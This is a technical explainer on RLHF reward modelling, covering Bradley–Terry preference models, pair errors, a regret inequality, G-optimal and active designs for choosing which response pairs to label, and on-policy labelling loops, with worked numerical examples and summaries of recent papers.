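# Which response comparisons a reward model must get right for RLHF to succeed

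## How errors on pairs of responses become a worse policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Given a prompt, such as a question, a language model has some probability of producing each possible response. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed this way is called a policy, written π. RLHF starts from a reference policy, π_ref, that can already follow instructions, and shifts its probabilities towards the responses that people prefer.

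*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first train a model to imitate responses written by people, which gives π_ref. Annotators then see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one record from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, the question was who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every response a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score well.

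The last step of RLHF trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score, without further input from the annotators. Every reward model misjudges some pairs of responses, so the policy is optimized for those mistakes too. Some of them ruin the trained policy, while others have no effect on it.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

The theory assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, y), a number for how good people find it. For a single prompt, r*(y) will do. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from their matches, turns rewards into choices:

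P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two equally good responses each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of comparisons, while one whose reward is higher by 0.2 wins only about 55%. Small differences therefore take many comparisons to detect. With a 55% win rate, it takes roughly 400 comparisons for the result to be two standard errors above 50%.

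*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the strong assumptions behind the formula. They are that every response has a fixed utility, that each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and that the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. The model also rules out circular preferences, and in its basic form it treats all annotators as interchangeable, which they are not. The arguments about which pairs matter mostly assume the model holds anyway, because the problem is hard enough even then.

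Given n labelled comparisons, in which y⁺ᵢ beat y⁻ᵢ on prompt xᵢ, maximum likelihood chooses the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable:

r̂ = the r that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, y⁺ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y⁻ᵢ)).

r is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. If training changes only that layer, fitting r is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

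Reward models are trained on few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times. A response in an RLHF dataset typically appears in one comparison, so N responses have N/2 labels, while estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models can work with fewer because they predict scores from features, which lets them extrapolate to responses that nobody has compared, but a large error in that extrapolation can go unnoticed.

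### Why the error belongs to pairs

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the likelihood, because the constant cancels in each difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). Comparisons therefore cannot reveal c(x), however many are collected. This does not matter, since the ranking of the responses stays the same. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that the shift also leaves the best policy unchanged when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from π_ref.

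So the error on a single response is close to meaningless. A reward model that scores every response ten points too high is wrong by ten everywhere and trains exactly the same policy as a perfect one. Some theorists fix the constant by convention: Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the coefficients of a linear reward to sum to zero, and Lee and colleagues subtract each prompt's average score under π_ref. Defining the error on pairs makes the convention unnecessary:

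δ(y, y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)].

A positive pair error means the reward model underestimates how much better y is than y′. Swapping the two responses flips the error's sign, and errors add along a chain of responses: δ(y, y″) = δ(y, y′) + δ(y′, y″).

Two measures are commonly used to summarize the pair errors in one number. The uniform pair error is the largest absolute pair error over a stated set of pairs. The mean squared pair error averages the squared errors, so it depends on how often each pair comes up. When both responses are drawn independently from π_ref, it equals twice the variance of r* − r̂ under π_ref, an identity that Lee and colleagues use.

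More labels drive the mean squared pair error to zero, but only on average over the kind of pairs that annotators saw. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) restates a bound for bounded rewards and a finite class R of candidate reward functions, which must contain the true one for such a bound to hold. With probability at least 1 − α, the mean squared pair error is at most c·κ²·log(|R|/α)/n, where c is a constant and κ depends on the curvature of σ.

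### Three reward models for one prompt

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D, where A has the highest true reward, and the final policy always gives the response with the highest learned reward. The policy's regret is the true reward of A minus the true reward of the response it gives.

| | A | B | C | D | Response given | Regret | Largest pair error | Mean squared pair error under π_ref |
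|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.599 | 0.001 | | | | |
| True reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | −1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.5 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Model 2 | 1.85 | 1.95 | 0 | −1 | B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.016 |
| Model 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 4 | D | 3 | 5.0 | 0.05 |

Neither the average error nor the largest error ranks the three models correctly. Model 1 has by far the worst average error, and its largest error is ten times that of model 2, but it causes no loss because its mistakes concern C and D, and it still scores both well below A. Model 2 does very well on both measures but causes a loss of 0.2. Counting misordered pairs does not distinguish these two models either, since each misorders exactly one of the six pairs.

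Model 3's average error is about a twentieth of model 1's, yet training against it produces a policy that always gives the worst response available. Its error on D barely affects the average because π_ref almost never produces D. Song and colleagues use the same effect in a proof about a related training method. In their example, a response with probability 1/n⁴ and an error of n adds only 1/n² to the mean squared error. As n grows, the mean squared error can therefore approach zero while the error on that response grows without limit.

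A little bad luck can produce something like model 3. Among 500 pairs from π_ref, about one contains D. D's most likely opponent is C, which it beats 27% of the time under Bradley–Terry. If D wins its only comparison, and the reward model has a separate score for each response, maximum likelihood pushes D's score up indefinitely. Real reward models share features across responses, which limits this increase but also lets errors on common responses spread to rare ones.

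### The regret inequality

What separates the three models is the error on one particular pair: the best response and the response that training arrives at. To see why, write V*(π) for the average true reward of a policy's responses and V̂(π) for their average learned reward. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward and π̂ the one that training outputs. The regret is V*(π*) − V*(π̂). Adding and subtracting the learned rewards splits it into three parts:

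regret = [V*(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V*(π̂)].

The middle part cannot be positive, because π̂ maximises the learned reward and π* therefore scores no higher. Drop it. What remains is the average of r* − r̂ over π*'s responses minus its average over π̂'s responses, and that is an average pair error:

**regret ≤ E[δ(y, y′)], where y comes from π* and y′ from π̂.**

The bound for each model depends only on its error on one pair of responses. For model 1, both responses are A, so the bound is zero. For model 2, the pair is A and B, and the error is 0.3 against a regret of 0.2. For model 3, the pair is A and D, and the error is 5 against a regret of 3. The error exceeds the regret by exactly the amount by which the model scores the other response above A, which is 0.1 for B in model 2 and 2 for D in model 3.

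Most RLHF systems do not maximise the learned reward alone. They subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[r*(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

with r̂ standing in for r* during training. The policy that maximises the learned version multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂(y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

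Song and colleagues prove that the inequality survives. Let π* now be the policy that maximises J, and write Ĵ for J with the learned reward. The same three-way split gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is again at most zero. In each outer part, the two terms concern the same policy, so their penalties cancel, leaving only r* − r̂. The right-hand side is again E[δ(y, y′)].

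However, the left-hand side now measures the loss in the penalised objective, not in true reward. To bound the loss in true reward, β·[KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)] must be added to the right-hand side. The same holds for any comparator policy in place of π*. A penalty can also change π̂. With a large enough β, model 3 would no longer lead to D, because D starts from a probability of 0.001.

Under a KL penalty, the size of the differences between rewards matters as well as their order, because exp(r̂(y)/β) determines how far probability moves. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same top response. Their argument is right for a policy that always gives the top-scoring response.

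The derivation assumes that training produces a π̂ that maximises its objective. If π̂ falls short of the maximum by η, the bound holds with η added. Falling short can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual family of training algorithms, which raises a response's probability at a rate proportional to its current probability. The paper proves that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either gives nearly the same policy up to a chosen time T. A policy trained briefly on model 3 might therefore never find D. The proof covers a single prompt, a simple linear policy and exact gradients. It also requires the probability of those responses to be exponentially small in T, so the guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. Assuming maximisation is therefore safer if the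 aim is a guarantee.

### The end of the pair that nobody can sample yet

The inequality suggests labeling pairs that match a response from π* with one from π̂, but developers can't sample from either policy when they choose the pairs. They don't know π*, although it is fixed, since it depends only on the true reward (and, with a penalty, on π_ref and β). π̂ is a harder problem because it doesn't exist yet. It depends on the learned reward, which depends on the labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) points out that developers often assemble comparisons in batches before annotation starts, because coordinating annotators is costly. They usually generate those comparisons from π_ref, which would pair A with D about once in 5,000 comparisons.

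Training selects π̂ for high learned reward, and a response can have high learned reward because the reward model overrates it. Training therefore favours those y′ for which δ(y, y′) is large. An average over pairs from π_ref does not account for this, so the bound on the labelled data does not directly give a bound on regret. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) considers the practical problem of measuring a reward model's error in a way that tracks the regret of the policy trained on it.

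Theorists have dealt in four ways with not knowing before training which responses the final policy π̂ will give. The first is to require accuracy on all pairs, so that it doesn't matter which response training arrives at. The second is to keep labelling the policy's responses during training, so that the data comes to include the ones that matter. The third is to change how training chooses the policy. Pessimism picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all reward functions consistent with the data, which allows a known reference policy's responses to replace π̂'s in the comparison. The fourth is to use the labels collected so far to discard responses that cannot be the best, and to require accuracy only among the rest. If the final policy is confined to those remaining candidates, they include both its responses and the best ones.

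## The case for accuracy on all pairs

If a reward model's uniform pair error over all pairs of responses is at most ε, the right-hand side of the regret inequality is also at most ε, whichever responses the final policy gives. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore has a regret of at most ε. With a KL penalty, the same bound holds for the penalised objective, for any β and any reference policy.

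This lets developers buy all their labels in one batch, before anyone knows what the best responses look like. They can then use the same reward model to train several policies with different penalties, or skip reinforcement learning and use best-of-N sampling, where a language model generates N responses and the reward model picks one. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) add that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the responses it compares, since one that finds the best of three may still misorder the other two.

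Requiring accuracy on all pairs may take too many labels. Ten responses make 45 pairs, a thousand make almost 500,000, and a language model can produce far more responses than that. The requirement is practical only if a label on one pair also reduces the error on others.

### Linear rewards and the design matrix

The usual way to get this sharing is to assume that the true reward is linear:

r*(x, y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩.

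Here φ is a known feature map that turns a prompt and a response into a list of d numbers, and θ* is an unknown list of d weights. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) suggests taking the features from a trained language model with its last layer removed. The feature difference of a pair is z = φ(y) − φ(y′), and the pair error is δ(y, y′) = ⟨θ* − θ̂, z⟩, so the reward model has to get d weights right, however many responses there are.

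Each comparison gives information about the weights along its own z. The design matrix adds this information up over the labelled pairs:

V = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where λ is a small positive number that keeps V invertible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds every pair error at once:

**|δ(y, y′)| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V · ‖φ(y) − φ(y′)‖_{V⁻¹}.**

The notation ‖u‖_M means √(uᵀMu). The first factor measures how far off the weights are and is the same for all pairs. Scheid and colleagues show that, for bounded rewards, it is at most about √d, up to constants and logarithms, whichever pairs the annotators label. The second factor is essentially the standard error of the predicted reward difference. It depends only on features, so developers can calculate it before they buy any labels.

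The earlier example with responses A to D shows how much the choice of pairs matters. This calculation gives each response its own score and ignores λ. If T comparisons pair independent draws from π_ref, the square of the second factor for A and D is 505/T, because D hardly ever appears. If the developers instead spread the T comparisons evenly over the six pairs, the square is 3/T. Sampling from π_ref takes about 170 times as many labels to reach the same value.

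### G-optimal design

A design gives each pair a share w(z) of the labels. The G-optimal design is the one that minimises the largest variance over all pairs:

g(w) = max over z of zᵀV(w)⁻¹z, where V(w) = Σ w(z)·zzᵀ.

With T labels, the variance for the worst pair is g(w)/T. No design can make g(w) smaller than d, because the average of zᵀV(w)⁻¹z over the labelled pairs, weighted by their shares, is the trace of V(w)⁻¹V(w), which is d. The maximum cannot be smaller than this average. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960 shows that the best design reaches d exactly, provided the feature differences span all d dimensions. This design also maximises the determinant of V(w) and needs at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs.

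In the four-response example, the even spread is G-optimal, and its largest variance is 3, the number of independent reward differences. A fifth response with its own score would raise that to 4. When responses share features, though, a new response only adds vectors to the same d-dimensional space, so the best design's largest variance is still d, however many responses there are.

### ODPO

Scheid and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm called ODPO, which chooses all its pairs before any labelling. The initial language model generates several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm lists the feature differences of all pairs that share a prompt. It then computes a nearly G-optimal design with the Frank–Wolfe method, which starts with equal shares and repeatedly increases the share of the pair with the largest variance, until the largest variance is close to d. Annotators label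 each pair in proportion to its share, sometimes more than once. A single maximum-likelihood fit gives θ̂, and for each prompt the algorithm picks the response with the highest learned reward.

The labelled pairs need not contain good responses. If the two best responses have almost the same features, comparing them gives little information about θ*, and comparing one of them with a worse response that has different features is more useful.

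The guarantee requires a linear reward, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, and at least d² comparisons. With high probability, the regret on the worst prompt in the pool is then of order d/√T, up to logarithms. The first factor contributes √d and the second contributes √(d/T).

No algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. For d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d², Scheid and colleagues prove that every method of choosing T pairs has some problem on which its regret is at least d·e⁻⁵/(4√T). In the problems used for the proof, each of the d weights has size √(d/T), which is too small for T comparisons to determine its sign reliably. Each of the d signs, if wrong, adds regret of order 1/√T.

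This lower bound is the best argument for accuracy on all pairs. It applies to regret, so it holds even for developers who only want a good response to each prompt. ODPO's upper bound comes from controlling the error on every pair. In the worst case, then, accuracy on all pairs takes no more labels than finding good responses, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Those constants are large, however. The standard version of BERT, one of the encoders Scheid and colleagues mention, produces 768 features, so the condition T ≥ d² requires about 590,000 comparisons. They say a dataset usually has between 1,000 and 100,000. With their explicit constants, the bound on expected regret falls below 2, the largest regret their assumptions allow, only after about two billion comparisons. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so ODPO may do much better than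 its guarantee, but the paper contains no experiments.

The design also requires the whole pool of prompts in advance. Scheid and colleagues consider a version in which prompts arrive one at a time and the algorithm must choose a pair from each before seeing the next. An adversary can then make the first T − 1 prompts differ only along one feature and the last only along another. If the true reward depends on the second feature alone, every comparison but the last is a coin flip, and the regret stays above a constant however large T is. A batch of prompts on one subject followed by deployment on another would cause the same problem without an adversary.

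### Random prompts and active preference optimisation

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts at random, as many developers do, can leave a constant regret. Its example has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) on every prompt but one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are θ* = s·(1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is s/2 higher on every prompt.

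If T prompts are drawn at random, with T much smaller than N, the odd prompt almost certainly stays unlabelled. With s = 2·log(N − 1), annotators almost certainly choose the better response every time, and maximum likelihood over weights of length at most s gives θ̂ = (s, 0). This estimate orders the two responses correctly on the other N − 1 prompts and wrongly on the odd one, where the regret is s/2.

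The result is about regret on the worst prompt. With 10,000 prompts, the regret is about 9.2 on one and zero on the rest, so the average is about 0.0009. Developers can ignore this result if they care about average quality, but probably not if the prompt with high regret is about a drug overdose.

Das and colleagues propose active preference optimisation (APO), which refits the reward model after every label, then queries the prompt and response pair with the largest uncertainty. In the example, APO reaches the odd prompt by its second query, because no other prompt gives information in that direction. APO's regret on the worst prompt is of order d·√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the rewards, where κ is a constant that comes from the sigmoid σ.

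For language models they use a simpler version, which labels pairs in batches and measures uncertainty with V. Because V doesn't depend on the labels, this version could choose all its pairs in advance if the feature map stays fixed. They tested it with GPT-2 on film reviews, using 5,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained against APO's reward model at 10% of the pairs won 60% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on a random 40%.

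The second test used Gemma-2b, a small open model, on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. With 2,000 labels for each method, APO's policy again won 60% of comparisons, judged by a separate reward model. Das and colleagues built the training set so that 4,500 of its 8,000 pairs were nearly tied, which they say makes random sampling more likely to hurt performance, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary data.

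### Lopsided comparisons and the worst case

κ is large because a comparison with an obvious winner carries little information. The information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. It is 0.25 for equal responses and about 0.000045 when their rewards differ by 10, so one comparison between equals is worth about 5,500 of the lopsided ones. κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that the assumptions allow, and it grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For a range of 10 it is about 22,000, which multiplies the regret bound by about 150.

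Scheid and colleagues keep this constant small by assuming that features and weights have length at most 1. Reward differences then can't exceed 2, so no response beats another more than 88% of the time. But a correct answer surely beats gibberish more often than that.

Sharper analysis has not removed the constant. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a more careful confidence set for θ* avoids the constant, but it returns in the regret bound. Das and colleagues think √κ is unavoidable when regret is measured in reward rather than in the probability of winning. The sigmoid also changes the design problem. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) points out that the G-optimal value is d for linear feedback but may be much larger under a sigmoid.

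A defender can answer that a pair with a large reward gap is easy to order even when the exact gap is hard to measure. Zhao and Jun build a method on this idea. They object that G-optimal design is based only on the width of each pair's confidence interval, not its location. If a wide interval lies entirely above zero, the order is already clear and another label is wasted. Their criterion therefore divides each pair's standard error by its true reward gap, which the algorithm has to estimate as labels arrive. On real preference data, their method learned from fewer labels than existing methods.

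But ordering every pair correctly requires labeling near ties, where mistakes matter least. A and B, for instance, need about 400 comparisons, and confusing them loses only 0.2. Zhao and Jun also have to assume that no pair ties exactly. If training uses a KL penalty, the sizes of the reward gaps matter as well as the order of the responses.

G-optimal design wastes labels in a different way. It is optimal for the worst case, in which any feature might decide which response is best, but on most prompts many responses are plainly bad. Spreading labels evenly over the pairs from A to D uses a sixth of them to compare A with B and another sixth to compare C with D, even though model 1's large errors on C and D did no harm.

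### When the features are wrong or still changing

So far we have assumed that the reward is exactly linear. Suppose instead that the best linear reward is off by up to ε on some responses. A prediction for one pair is a weighted sum of the results on labelled pairs, and under a G-optimal design the absolute weights can add up to √d. Small errors on the labelled pairs can therefore accumulate to ε√d on another pair, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce this error.

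Research on linear bandits, where a learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons, has studied this case closely. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) uses the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to get positive results for approximately linear rewards. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) gives the same form of error, of order ε√s, for a G-optimal design that uses only s of the features. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), polynomially many samples are enough to find an option within about ε√d of the best, but on some hard problems any method needs far more samples to do better. With 768 features, √d is about 28, so an approximation error of 0.05 could grow to 1.4.

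Developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features φ change along with θ, and a design that was optimal for the old features may be poor for the new ones. *Multi-task Representation Learning for Pure Exploration in Linear Bandits* (2023) partly addresses this problem. It shows that if the learner already has a good estimate of a k-dimensional linear feature map from related tasks, a G-optimal design on the estimated features keeps the variance of every pair at or below 4k. This result applies to linear maps close to the true one, not to a neural network in the middle of training.

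Han and colleagues do allow smooth nonlinear rewards. They compute their design from the reference policy's parameters and prove that it is within a constant factor of the best possible design. The factor depends on the distance between those parameters and the ones that give π*. Their theory still requires a model that can represent π* exactly, which they list as a limitation.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) offer a more practical defence in *Reviving The Classics*. They conjecture that the embeddings of large language models are already close to linear features for the reward, so that classical designs work on the last layer. They admit that the method depends on a well-trained embedding.

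### Tests on language models

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B to prompts from Anthropic's two dialogue datasets. An existing reward model labeled the pairs in place of annotators. After each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels, they retrained a small network on the language model's embeddings. They measured how well the network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

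The best method Shen and colleagues tested was D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of an information matrix. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, maximising the determinant of V is equivalent to G-optimal design, so the result gives ODPO's approach partial support. However, the winning version weights each pair by the estimated p(1 − p) to avoid lopsided comparisons, and the unweighted determinant, which is close to what ODPO maximises, did worse. The weights require an existing reward model, and smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the results. Both points count against collecting every label in one batch.

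Han and colleagues use a single batch of comparisons and train the policy on it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In one test, GPT-2-large generated eight film reviews for each of 175 prompts, and the design chose one pair per prompt. The resulting policies had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than policies trained on arbitrary pairs. In another test, the design selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data for training Pythia-2.8B. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting policies had higher win rates at all three sampling temperatures than policies trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

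However, for a linear reward, their criterion is proportional to the average variance over pairs drawn from π*, so it doesn't require accuracy on all pairs. π_ref stands in for π*, which isn't known yet. Even so, choosing pairs in proportion to π_ref did badly in their simulations, because the most useful pairs to label may not be the ones where accuracy matters most. Transductive design makes this distinction explicit. These experiments show that choosing pairs carefully works better than choosing carelessly from the same pool of responses, but they don't compare accuracy on all pairs with accuracy on a smaller set that matters more.

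"All pairs" means all pairs in the pool, so the guarantee covers only those pairs and any new pair whose feature difference is a weighted average of theirs. Developers usually fill the pool from π_ref, and a trained policy may give responses with quite different features. In the four-response example, a pool of eight responses has a 0.8% chance of containing D. Developers can enlarge the pool, since generating responses is cheap compared with labelling them, but they would need about 700 responses for an even chance of including D.

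## The case for pairs drawn from the policy being trained

During training, the reward model scores only the responses that the policy writes. A wrong score on a response that the policy never writes has no effect. So perhaps developers only need to keep the reward model accurate on pairs of the policy's own responses, collecting new labels as the policy changes.

### A single training step

Policy gradient training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. That direction is E[r(y)·∇log π(y)], where y is a response from the policy and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. The average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's responses is zero, because the probabilities must keep summing to one. If the policy writes a second, independent response y′, the products of one response's reward with the other's ∇log π therefore average to zero, and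 the gradient equals

**½·E[(r(y) − r(y′))·(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))], with y and y′ both from π.**

One step thus depends on the reward only through differences between pairs of the current policy's responses. The KL penalty adds a term of its own, but that term doesn't involve the reward. Training on r̂ instead of r* changes the gradient by an average of pair errors, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of that change to

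√(½·E[δ(y, y′)²]·E‖∇log π(y)‖²).

So a small mean squared pair error under the current policy is enough for one good step if the step uses the exact gradient. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt can change the updates of PPO, a widely used RLHF algorithm, even though the reward differences stay the same.

The earlier example with responses A to D shows that an accurate first training step does not guarantee a good final result. Suppose the policy starts at π_ref and has one adjustable parameter per response. Model 3, which badly overrates the rare response D, gives a first gradient that differs from the true one by about 1% of its length, but training to the end on this model produces the worst response. Model 1 misjudges C and D but still ranks A first. Its first gradient differs from the true one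 by about 80%, yet training to the end on it produces the best response.

### From the current policy to the final one

After many training steps, the reward model errors that matter are those on the responses the policy gives by then. With model 3 and a KL penalty, D's probability under the trained policy is 1.7% at β = 1, 15% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.25. Labels on pairs from π_ref provide almost no information about D. If the developers first train with β = 1 and then collect labels on pairs from the resulting policy, D appears in about 3% of pairs, and annotators prefer A or B to it about 95% of the time. Refitting the reward model on those labels lowers D's score before D becomes the policy's most common response.

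This suggests a loop:

1. Fit the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
2. Train the policy against it, usually with a KL penalty.
3. Generate pairs of responses to new prompts with the updated policy, have annotators compare them, add the labels to the data and return to step 1.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) sets out these steps and cites Claude and the LLaMA models as systems built this way. If another round no longer changes the policy, the current policy is the final one, and the labels cover its responses. The regret inequality compares those responses with the best policy's, which the labels may still not cover.

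Drawing both responses from the current policy is not quite the best way to choose pairs. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) studies this for DPO, which treats β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the learned reward. Maximum likelihood responds to errors in the predicted probability of winning, while the policy gradient depends on errors in the reward difference. Because the sigmoid flattens out for large differences, maximum likelihood gives too little weight to pairs with a large gap.

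Feng and colleagues' method draws some pairs from the current policy as usual. For the others, it takes one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high learned reward and one from a version tilted towards low. In the right proportions, this makes lopsided pairs, whose responses differ widely in learned reward, more common by exactly the factor by which the sigmoid's slope shrinks their effect on the fitting gradient. That gradient then points along the true policy gradient, up to a second-order error. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in rounds, with an existing reward model in place of annotators, the method cut labelling and computing costs by over 40%. The best design in Shen and colleagues' tests avoided lopsided pairs, so the two sets of findings conflict on which of the policy's pairs should be labelled.

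### How quickly old labels lose their value

Between two rounds of labelling, the policy moves away from the responses that annotators saw. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on the prompts and responses in its training distribution. When the reward model predicts the average reward of a new policy π, it is off by at most

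C·√L, where C ≤ C_prompt·C_policy.

C is the root mean square, under the old distribution of prompts and responses, of the new distribution's density divided by the old one's. C_prompt is the same quantity for prompts alone, and C_policy is the largest value of this quantity for the responses to any one prompt. The bound requires that the old distribution can produce everything the new one can. It also uses errors on single responses. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, so the bound needs a convention to fix that constant.

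For model 3, √L is 0.16 under π_ref. If the new policy always gives D, C_policy is √(1/0.001), or about 32. Their product is 5, exactly how much model 3 overrates D, so here the bound is as tight as it can be.

Labelling the new policy's responses fixes this quickly. If a share c of the labelled responses comes from the new policy, the density ratio can't exceed 1/c, and C_policy is at most 1/√c. If half the labelled responses come from the new policy, C_policy is at most 1.41, however far the policy has moved.

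Collecting new labels on old prompts doesn't reduce C_prompt. Suppose a tenth of the labelled prompts concern medicine but half of the users' prompts do, and the prompts are otherwise alike. C_prompt is then 1.67, whichever policy generates the responses. Separating the two factors is useful because they need different remedies. Tang and colleagues don't derive how many labels to allocate to each.

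The bound is good evidence for labelling the policy's own responses if the aim is to know how good the policy is. Regret also depends on how good the best policy is, which the bound doesn't cover unless π is the best policy.

### Coverage that improves with each round

Kim, Yun and colleagues prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (ICLR 2026) that later rounds of the loop get easier. The version they study uses DPO, samples both responses from the current policy and fits each update only to the newest batch.

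Their theory assumes Bradley–Terry choices and policies of the form π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩), with feature vectors of length at most 1. The target policy π* maximises the penalised true objective. It must belong to this family, with weights θ* at most a distance R from the starting point, and its responses must vary in every feature direction. The coverage of π* by a policy π is the smallest number C for which the feature covariance of π* is at most C times that of π. C(r) is the largest value of C among policies within distance r of the target. The theory also assumes that C(r) does not grow too irregularly with r. C(r) never exceeds e^(2r).

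With n labels per round, a policy at distance r from the target produces data that bring the next policy to within a distance r′, where

r′² ≈ (constant/n)·C(r).

If the first batch is large enough to make r′ smaller than r, the new policy covers the target better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

The effect can be strong. For example, if C(r) = e^(2r), the starting distance is 5, and the batch size gives r′² = e^(2r)/4000, then four batches, each drawn from the current policy, reduce the guaranteed distance from 5 to 2.35, 0.17, 0.019 and finally 0.016. If the developers instead label all four batches from the initial policy, the guaranteed distance falls only to 1.17, and matching 0.016 would take about 21,000 batches.

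The general rates show the same gap. To bring θ within ε of θ*, any method that labels only the initial policy's responses needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case. The loop needs about R²/ε² or C(R)·log(R/ε), whichever is larger, ignoring other logarithmic factors. These rates assume β is about 1/R, which keeps the true rewards bounded. In the paper's experiments, the loop also beat DPO trained only on the first round's data.

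But the first batch must still be large enough to make up for C(R), which can be exponential in R. In the numerical example, a batch one fifth as large gives a guaranteed distance of 5.2 after the first round, which is worse than the starting point, so the guaranteed distance never starts to shrink. Coverage improvement therefore explains why labeled pairs should come from the current policy once it has learned something about the target, but it doesn't show that the policy will learn it in the first place.

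Kim and colleagues remove this dependence with a G-optimal design. In each round, half of the pairs come from the current policy and half from the design, which developers can compute before training. Two rounds are then enough, with about dR²/ε² labels each, where d is the number of features and the error is measured only in the directions in which π*'s responses vary. This result relies on labels for the design's pairs, so it supports the case for accuracy on all pairs rather than the case for pairs from the policy. Computing the design exactly would require listing every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model, so developers would have to approximate it with a pool of generated responses.

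### Rare responses and the sign of the error

Each round makes the reward model accurate on average over the policy's responses, but its error on a rare response can still be large, as with D under π_ref. If a response has a probability of one in a million, the error on it can be as large as about 7 even when the mean squared pair error is 0.0001. The response appears in about one pair in 500,000, so annotators will probably never see it.

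If the reward model overrates the response, training makes it more common, so annotators see it and their labels correct the score, as with D. But if the reward model underrates the response, training makes it rarer still, so annotators don't see it and can't correct the score.

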